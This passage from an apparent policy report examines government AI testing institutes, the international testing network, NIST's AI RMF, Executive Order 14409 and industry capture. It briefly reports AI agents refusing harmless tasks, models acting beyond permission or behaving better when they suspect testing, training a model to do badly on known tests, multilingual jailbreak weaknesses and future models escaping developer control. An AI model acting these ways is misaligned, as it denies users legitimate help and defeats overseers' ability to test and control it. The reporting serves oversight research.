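The others differed more from the original. According to the Centre for Future Generations, Singapore used its Digital Trust Centre, set up in June 2022, well before the Bletchley summit. France relied on a national computing research institute and a national measurement laboratory. The EU's AI Office had regulatory powers that the founding institutes never had.

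Institutes in many countries researched how to test models, but few tested models before release. The Centre's 2024 comparison listed such tests only for the British and American institutes, while Japan's institute worked on how to design evaluations. A developer has little reason to give an unfinished model to ten governments. Some AI companies told the Centre that they worked with UK AISI because it did the best work. Funding may also have helped UK AISI, since Britain had committed £100 million, compared with about $37 million for Singapore's centre.

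Some of these governments would probably have tested AI without the British and American example. Singapore already had its centre, and the EU needed an office to carry out the AI Act. Japan and Australia are better evidence of imitation. Australia had announced no detailed plans in 2024, but by July 2026 it had an AI Safety Institute that contributed to the network's guidance, according to the Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Australia chose that name after Britain and the United States had dropped the word "safety" from the names of their institutes.

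### What did the joint tests find?

The institutes formed a network in San Francisco in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, the first chair. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. The largest sum for the first year, $3.8 million, was to come through USAID, the American aid agency, which the Trump administration closed in 2025.

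Just before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same public tests to the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They got different scores, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* sets out:

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first result | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
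| School mathematics, after comparing code | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

The gap in mathematics came from how each team's software picked out the model's final answer and how much text it let the model write. The three teams found this by sharing their code and reading the transcripts together, and Singapore then updated its score. In the reading test, the American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer improving the instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. If governments restricted any model that scored above 80 on some dangerous task, a nine-point difference could lead two of them to opposite decisions about the same model.

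Singapore's correction is a small but well-documented case of influence, because a government body changed its result after working with foreign partners.

Singapore led the second exercise, which tested two models that anyone could download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though within about 10 to 15 percentage points. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. Of the 699 original prompts, 400 came from MLCommons' AILuminate and 251 from a dataset developed by Meta. Government testers have therefore taken up AILuminate more clearly than the leading developers have, few of whom publish their scores on it. The results could put little pressure on either developer, because Vij and colleagues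 did not reveal which model did worse.

Members did not have equal influence over the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies Kenya's part as "extractive collaboration" because Kenya did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. The criticism is fair, although people from each participating institute judged the answers in their assigned languages, and their judgement took precedence over the AI grader's. Kenya had somewhat more say in the third exercise, for which it wrote ten of the fraud tasks.

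The third exercise tested AI agents. UK AISI led the part on cybersecurity, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The AI Office is a regulator, so regulators can evidently take part in this kind of work, at least when no developer has to trust them with an unreleased model. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% and 23% for the two agents in Singapore's part.

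These failure rates include agents that refused a harmless task and, in some cases, agents that couldn't work the tools, so a failure did not always mean harm. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The finding about graders is probably more useful to other testers. The two AI models that graded the agents disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and language, and were usually more lenient. An institute that relied on them alone would tend to overestimate safety.

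### What part does the United States play now?

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator. The 2024 mission statement had aimed at a common understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations". Under the new purpose, members can agree on how to measure a danger without agreeing on how to respond to it.

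They have made some progress on measurement. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists points members agreed on, such as repeatable methods and attention to different languages and cultures. Members did not settle whether evaluators should start with a theory of how the ability being measured could cause harm.

The United States is still a member but has taken less part in the shared testing. Its institute hosted the San Diego meeting, yet neither the language report nor the agent report lists it as a participant. NIST promised in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the institute had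 no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

Even so, American work is the main basis for the network's first joint guidance, which members completed around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) explicitly builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated tests of language models. It follows three of NIST's design principles, that results should be comparable, that tests should resemble real use, and that evaluators should control costs. This is the best evidence that a NIST text has shaped official guidance abroad. But the draft made less difference than this suggests, because the British and Singaporean institutes had enough experience to write something similar without it. The guidance also draws on a Singaporean testing kit and uses the term "capability elicitation" where NIST had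 "performance optimisation".

The guidance covers only a narrow part of testing. It excludes attacks on safeguards, most questions specific to agents, and studies of whether a model helps people more than an internet search would. These are among the most important tests for hacking and weapons risks. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says members will turn to agents next.

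The US government may have more influence on its allies through American companies than through the network. In October 2026 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share unreleased models with UK AISI, and had since dropped the request (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). If the report is right, the request could help explain why both companies were reportedly withholding models in September. UK AISI's access to models would then have depended more on the US government than on its own skill and money.

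### What does a match in a crosswalk prove?

NIST also reaches other countries through crosswalks, tables that match the parts of one framework to the parts of another. In 2023 it worked with Singapore on a crosswalk for AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, and in 2024 it worked with Japan on two for the Japanese AI Guidelines for Business. The illustrative row below simplifies and combines several crosswalks, including one for ISO/IEC 42001.

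| AI RMF | Japan's guidelines | Singapore's AI Verify | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 2.11: evaluate fairness and bias, and document the results | Fairness principle: try to avoid unfair bias and discrimination | Fairness principle: test results across groups and check the firm's procedures | Control A.5.4: assess effects on individuals and groups |

The match shows that all four texts deal with the same concern, so a bank that has tested its loan model under the AI RMF can reuse much of the evidence with a customer in Tokyo or Singapore. But their requirements differ, and the match doesn't show that they are equally strict. The bank with the 14-point gap in approvals could probably produce paperwork for every column without narrowing the gap.

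A match between two frameworks doesn't show which influenced the other. Singapore launched AI Verify in May 2022, eight months before NIST published the final AI RMF. Japan's guidelines came out in April 2024, so the AI RMF could have influenced them, but a match could also be explained by the AI principles that Japan and the United States both adopted in 2019 at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. NIST has borrowed from abroad too. Its definition of an AI system draws on the OECD principles and an ISO/IEC standard, and its definition of risk draws on ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management.

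### International and European standards

ISO and IEC, which published ISO/IEC 42001, write AI standards in a joint committee where national delegations have equal votes, so American experts can argue for NIST's approach but can't impose it.

The European standards for the AI Act are a harder test of NIST's reach. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing them at the Commission's request. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, a firm that follows it is presumed to meet the parts of the Act that the standard covers. The drafters could have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged for quality management, but in October 2025 they released a separate draft, prEN 18286, for comment. One legal difference is that ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF let a firm decide how much risk to accept, whereas the AI Act requires it to protect health, safety and fundamental rights whatever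 its own preference. Following the AI RMF would give a firm useful records for European compliance, but not the legal presumption.

Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, argued that the institutes were well placed to improve this system. They have technical experts inside government, they already cooperate across borders, and they can bring together companies and researchers at home. The formal process needs the help, because ISO and IEC typically revise standards every five years and charge for most of them. Fort compared three groupings:

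- **Countries that signed a declaration at the 2024 Seoul summit** could act quickly and with expertise, but other countries might not accept the result.
- **The United States and China, perhaps with those signatories,** could agree on basic measures such as plans for responding to incidents.
- **The full ISO/IEC committee** would have the most legitimacy, but would be slow and have less expertise in frontier AI.

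The record since then supports part of Fort's argument. The network, whose members are mostly Seoul signatories, took 20 months from its launch to publish free guidance. NIST has also published work on the statistics of model tests and on monitoring AI systems after release. IAPS reports a criticism that institutes may duplicate existing standards bodies, but these publications mostly concern testing, where Fort found formal standards limited.

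None of it is a formal international standard, however, and it lacks safety thresholds for frontier models, which Fort thought the Seoul group was best suited to produce. Governments and companies agreed in Seoul to develop shared thresholds, and the Centre for Future Generations expected them by the Paris summit in February 2025. The 2026 guidance sets none and doesn't explain how to interpret results. This is probably due less to a lack of expertise than to the fact that a threshold, unlike a shared testing method, commits a government to treating some models as too dangerous.

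### How far do Western bodies reach in China?

China attended the Bletchley summit but was not in the network when it launched, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted, and it has not joined since. It has similar bodies of its own, including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which calls itself Beijing-AISI. In February 2025, several Chinese universities, laboratories and research institutes also launched the China AI Safety and Development Association to take part in international discussions.

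Chinese experts know the Western work well. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) lists the AI RMF and the network among national efforts, alongside China's own AI Safety Governance Framework. Zeng heads Beijing-AISI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh works at the University of Cambridge. This is evidence of reach, but the paper recommends a global system centred on the United Nations, not an expansion of the network.

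Chinese companies have also made promises that resemble Western ones. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by China's AI Industry Alliance. These included setting up safety teams, testing their models for weaknesses and protecting their data. The Seoul commitments, made seven months earlier, may have served as a model. But China had issued binding rules on generative AI in July 2023, before Britain and the United States announced their institutes, so these companies already had domestic reasons to do much of this.

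Zhipu, now Z.ai, is a more direct test because it signed the Seoul commitments itself. It was not among the 12 companies that METR later found had published a safety framework.

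## How do money, politics and industry ties affect their influence?

Politics has affected these bodies more than money has, at least in the United States. Since June 2025 the Trump administration has rewritten the US testing institute's mandate, replaced its leaders, restricted what it publishes and given the National Security Agency (NSA) the final say on which models need special review. The institute's small budget makes it easier to push aside. But UK AISI has about eight times as much money, and Anthropic still withheld a model from it. Companies are in close contact with all of these bodies, but there is much less evidence that they control the government bodies.

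### What the bodies can spend

CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November 2026. That implies UK AISI gets roughly $80 million a year.

A small budget can make a dangerous model look safer, because testers may have to end test runs early. It also limits salaries, and frontier developers want the same specialists and can pay them far more. A small institute has to rely on partners too, as CAISSI relied on Scale AI to build its chemistry test.

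A bigger budget probably helps a tester get access to models indirectly. It doesn't give the tester a right to see them, but developers have more reason to cooperate with testers who find flaws their own staff missed.

The AI RMF needs much less money to stay influential than an AI safety institute does. NIST writes the document, and the firms that use it pay to implement it. If Congress cut NIST's budget, new profiles would come more slowly, but a bank could go on using the existing framework for years. An institute that stops testing, however, loses most of its influence by the next generation of models.

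The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund started in 2023 with more than $10 million, about what CAISI receives in a year. The Forum's own spending understates its resources because its members pay for the expensive tests themselves.

### How the US institute lost two directors

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name and mandate on June 3, 2025. Its original mission had been to lead federal work on AI safety and trust, according to MeriTalk. Lutnick made it "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce statement. The word "demonstrable" narrows the job, because it is far easier to demonstrate that a model writes working attack code than that a future model might escape its developer's control.

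In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the institute, and dropped him within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports the department's account that it picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* blames the White House and attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. That is plausible, because earlier in the year the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

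Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick that the White House had reportedly ousted both directors. The evidence of an ouster is decent for Burns but thin for Fall. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director only on June 30, took over as acting head. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had still not done so in November.

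In May, between the two departures, the department also took down the part of its website describing the institute's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. According to Transformer, it gave no explanation.

### When did the reports stop?

The halt began in early June 2026. On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Three weeks later Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let it publish again, in a letter included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). In November the Associated Press still described the institute as having stopped publishing its research.

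That description is too strong, because the institute published at least five documents after the reported halt:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| July 17 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Chinese model |
| July | Assessment of Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Chinese model |
| September 17 | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Chinese model |
| October | Guidance on incidents during training and testing | Voluntary practices for developers |
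| November 24 | Draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do harmful tasks | Methods for testers |

The first gap was therefore short. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated July 8, and NIST released it nine days later, a little over five weeks after the Journal's story. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic staff, cites the September assessment. NIST's November document, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until February 2027.

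The most likely explanation is that the pause applies only to reviews of American developers' models. All three assessments in the table concern Chinese models, whose developers have no confidentiality agreement with the institute. Alternatively, officials may have approved each exception separately.

If the pause covers only American models, it reduced public reporting less than the headlines suggested. Since the institute was renamed in 2025, every assessment on NIST's list of its news that identifies a model has been of a Chinese one. The last public reports on American models seem to be from the joint tests with UK AISI in late 2024, about 18 months before anyone reported a pause.

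The institute's assessments of Chinese models have also reportedly become narrower. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the institute to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna's letter cites reports that the latest assessments leave this out. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the administration simply wants to publicise whatever makes Chinese competitors look bad.

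### What Executive Order 14409 does

The text of the June 2026 order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review with four steps:

1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified test of how well a model can hack, and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building crosses the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
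3. If the model crosses it, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies.

The 30 days end when partners get access, which may be well before the public does. If a developer plans to give a model to partners on May 1 and to the public on June 1, the government could start work on April 1, 61 days before the public release. If the developer had no early partners, the government might have only 30 days. Because the order allows "up to" 30 days, a developer could offer a week and still comply.

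The May draft allowed 90 days of access, but some industry officials wanted 14, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR (2026). The final figure is much closer to 14, but that doesn't prove the industry officials caused the change, since some government officials may also have thought 90 days too long.

The order does not name the institute that had been testing frontier models for two years. It requires the lead agencies only to consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director. Even that requirement was missing from the May draft, according to BGR's comparison. The Journal reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing.

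There is a reasonable case for choosing the NSA. Its staff know how governments attack and defend networks, and they can use classified information that civilian testers normally can't. The institute's 2025 mandate put it in charge of unclassified evaluations, so a classified test was likely to go elsewhere. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, and chemical and biological weapons remain among the institute's main subjects.

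The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies two practical weaknesses. The order provides no new money, so agencies must pay for the work from existing budgets. Participation is also voluntary, so the review could miss important models if a large developer declines.

The order rules out using the review as a licence to release a model. But according to the same analysis, the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The analysis doesn't connect the suspension to any test by the government's testing institute. The US government can therefore restrict a model, even though the institute cannot.

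### A testing framework that the public can't read

A White House official told Reuters that the administration had finished the details of the voluntary AI safety tests at the start of August, but did not explain how the government would measure or report the results (Rozen, 2026). The next day, several large technology companies went to Washington to review what Forlini (2026) describes as the current draft. If it was still a draft, they may have been able to change it.

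The White House decided not to publish the framework. According to Fortune (2026), the companies present agreed to the arrangement, while everyone else had to guess which models it covers, where the thresholds lie and who the trusted partners are. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports an industry concern that companies outside the briefing would not volunteer because they knew too little about what they would be volunteering for. Officials nonetheless told the companies that they planned a public event to promote the framework.

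Parts of the framework should be secret, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do badly on them, and an attacker could learn which weaknesses the government worries about. But neither reason applies to the rules on who can take part, how long a review lasts or how a company can challenge a decision.

Objections came from across the political spectrum. In a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators asked for a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework" and an unclassified explanation of how the administration limits access to models. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) made a libertarian case against the secrecy in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*.

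The most detailed criticism is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It recommends adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and having NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Unlike private auditors, these centres don't depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be better placed to resist a developer than to contradict the NSA. Publishing criteria for partners would be cheaper than adding assessors and would reveal nothing about the test.

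### Closer to the White House

The October 2026 plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House would have them report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters, citing The Information. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute about six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the job. Two former officials told the Associated Press that, by November, institute officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

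Critics of the move fear that the White House will alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. They want nonpartisan experts to judge questions such as whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Others argue that a tester closer to the president would have more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

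The critics have the better evidence so far. Cairncross was, according to the Journal, one of the officials who told the institute to stop publishing in June, and he would supervise its senior staff under the October plan. The extra money had not appeared by November. The argument about prominence still deserves some weight, because even an independent institute has little influence if its findings never reach decision-makers. A public report criticising an American model would be good evidence against the critics, and a larger budget request would also support the other side.

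These changes leave the important decisions with the White House and the security agencies. The NSA's director decides which models get special review, and the White House has controlled what the public learns. Trump also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar, and announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). CAISI still has a part in the testing framework, according to Reuters, so its results may influence the NSA's decisions. Outsiders can't tell whether they do, because both the results and the decisions are secret.

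Transformer concludes that the American system for vetting models "has little influence over real outcomes". That is a fair description of the institute's position inside the government, where officials could remove its director and suppress its reports without changing any law. It may be too harsh on the institute's private work with developers, which has led them to repair some safeguards.

### Has UK AISI avoided the same pressure?

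British ministers also changed their institute's direction, but much less. In February 2025 the government dropped "safety" from the institute's name and said it would concentrate on serious security risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration in the same week, so many people saw the new name as a gesture towards Washington.

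The institute changed its name more than its work. In 2026 it investigated whether models attack targets without permission and whether they behave better when they suspect they are being tested, which is safety research in the ordinary sense. It also kept publishing criticism of American developers, while the US institute's public assessments covered Chinese models.

UK AISI is also more central to its government than CAISSI is. Transformer describes it as the main British office for overseeing frontier AI, whereas CAISSI competes with the NSA, the Treasury and several White House offices. Other British agencies act on UK AISI's findings, as the National Cyber Security Centre did after the December tests of OpenAI's models.

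UK AISI's larger budget is a cause and a result of this position. Ministers who rely on an institute have a reason to fund it, and a well-funded institute gives them better evidence. But ministers can't protect it from American politics. If the White House did ask developers to withhold unreleased models, as the Telegraph reported, American politics may have harmed UK AISI more than British politics has.

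### Which topics must the AI RMF drop?

The AI Action Plan also directed NIST to revise the AI RMF by removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. More than 16 months later, NIST is still working on the revision and has not replaced the 2023 version.

A literal edit would remove little from the framework itself. The clearest target is a category under Govern that asks organisations to prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. The outcome on environmental effects mentions sustainability but not climate change. Most of the material on misinformation is in a separate document, the generative AI profile.

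The bank with the 14-point gap in loan approvals would still have to measure that gap, because the framework's outcome on fairness and bias is separate from its category on workforce diversity. NIST would also find it awkward to delete fairness, since Congress told it to define the term. A broader edit could still weaken the framework, for instance by keeping the word "fairness" but dropping the comparison between groups.

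The revision could also have legal effects in Texas, because the defence in state law refers to the latest version of the generative AI profile. If NIST deleted the profile's actions on false information, a Texas company would no longer need to carry them out to use that defence.

NIST has been quicker to follow the president's wishes on vocabulary. Its 2017 page about its AI work is now titled *Super intelligence*, and its recent guidance uses "SI" throughout. The new initials make little difference to what firms do, but they make the documents harder to match with foreign standards and state laws, which all refer to AI.

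The political pressure may eventually reduce the framework's reach more than it changes the content. Part of the framework's appeal is that NIST wrote it in the open. If each new president removes some topics and adds others, companies with customers in several countries will have good reason to organise their work around ISO/IEC 42001 and treat NIST's framework as an extra. Defenders of the revision can fairly reply that NIST is a government agency and an elected administration is entitled to change voluntary guidance.

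### Is this contact or capture?

Industry has captured a government body if companies' influence leads the body to regularly put their interests ahead of the public's. Contact between companies and government bodies is much more common than capture, and often useful. NIST couldn't write sensible guidance on testing models without talking to people who test them. Showing capture would require evidence that companies' influence changed a particular decision in their favour.

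| Body | Industry's main hold on it | Documented contact | What would show capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST (for the AI RMF) | Expertise and comments on drafts | Workshops and written comments | Companies' requests weakening a final text over better objections |
| CAISSI | Access to models | Testing agreements; meetings about the August framework | A finding softened or withheld at a developer's request |
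| UK AISI | Access to models | Research partnerships; staff from AI companies | The same |
| Frontier Model Forum | Money, membership and board seats | Members run it | Nothing to capture, since it belongs to the industry |
| Partnership on AI | Part of its funding | Joint drafting with critics of the industry | Corporate partners repeatedly overruling the others |

Comments on drafts are the easiest kind of contact to study. In September 2024 a trade association with nearly 400 members wrote to the US institute about its draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models (SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024)). The institute later published a second draft. A researcher could compare both drafts with all the comments and count how often the institute accepted suggestions from companies, academics and campaigners. A high rate for companies would need careful interpretation, because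 some of their suggestions would have corrected technical errors.

The Frontier Model Forum has been in contact with NIST about information sharing, a subject in which its members have a lot at stake. The slides for a May 2026 workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), include a part on the Forum's information sharing. Five months later, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which advises developers to notify the government when an agent goes beyond its instructions and to share information publicly. Developers would probably have preferred to keep more of this private, so the document is mild evidence against industry capture, but all ten of its practices are voluntary.

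Staff move between the institutes and AI developers. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind, and Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, joined Anthropic after leaving government. An official who hopes for a job at a developer may hesitate to embarrass it. But a government that refused to hire anyone from the leading companies would have trouble finding people who can test their models. Burns seems to have lost the post because he had worked at Anthropic, which is the opposite of what a simple theory of capture predicts.

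The August framework comes closest to regulatory capture. A few of the largest companies saw rules that their smaller competitors could not, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited the White House the week before to discuss the tests and his company's upcoming models. This is good evidence of privileged access, but it doesn't show that any company got a threshold raised or a test removed. Only the successive drafts could show that. The administration also had its own reasons for secrecy, and part of the industry opposed it.

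OpenAI's reasons for supporting the institute are similarly unclear. In early June 2026, days before news of the publishing halt, it called for a stronger institute, and it has urged policymakers to give the institute more money. It may want better tests because a competitor's unsafe model could damage the whole industry. It may also prefer a voluntary tester to a regulator with the power to block a release. Its lobbying on the three bills in Congress that would create such a regulator should show which motive matters more.
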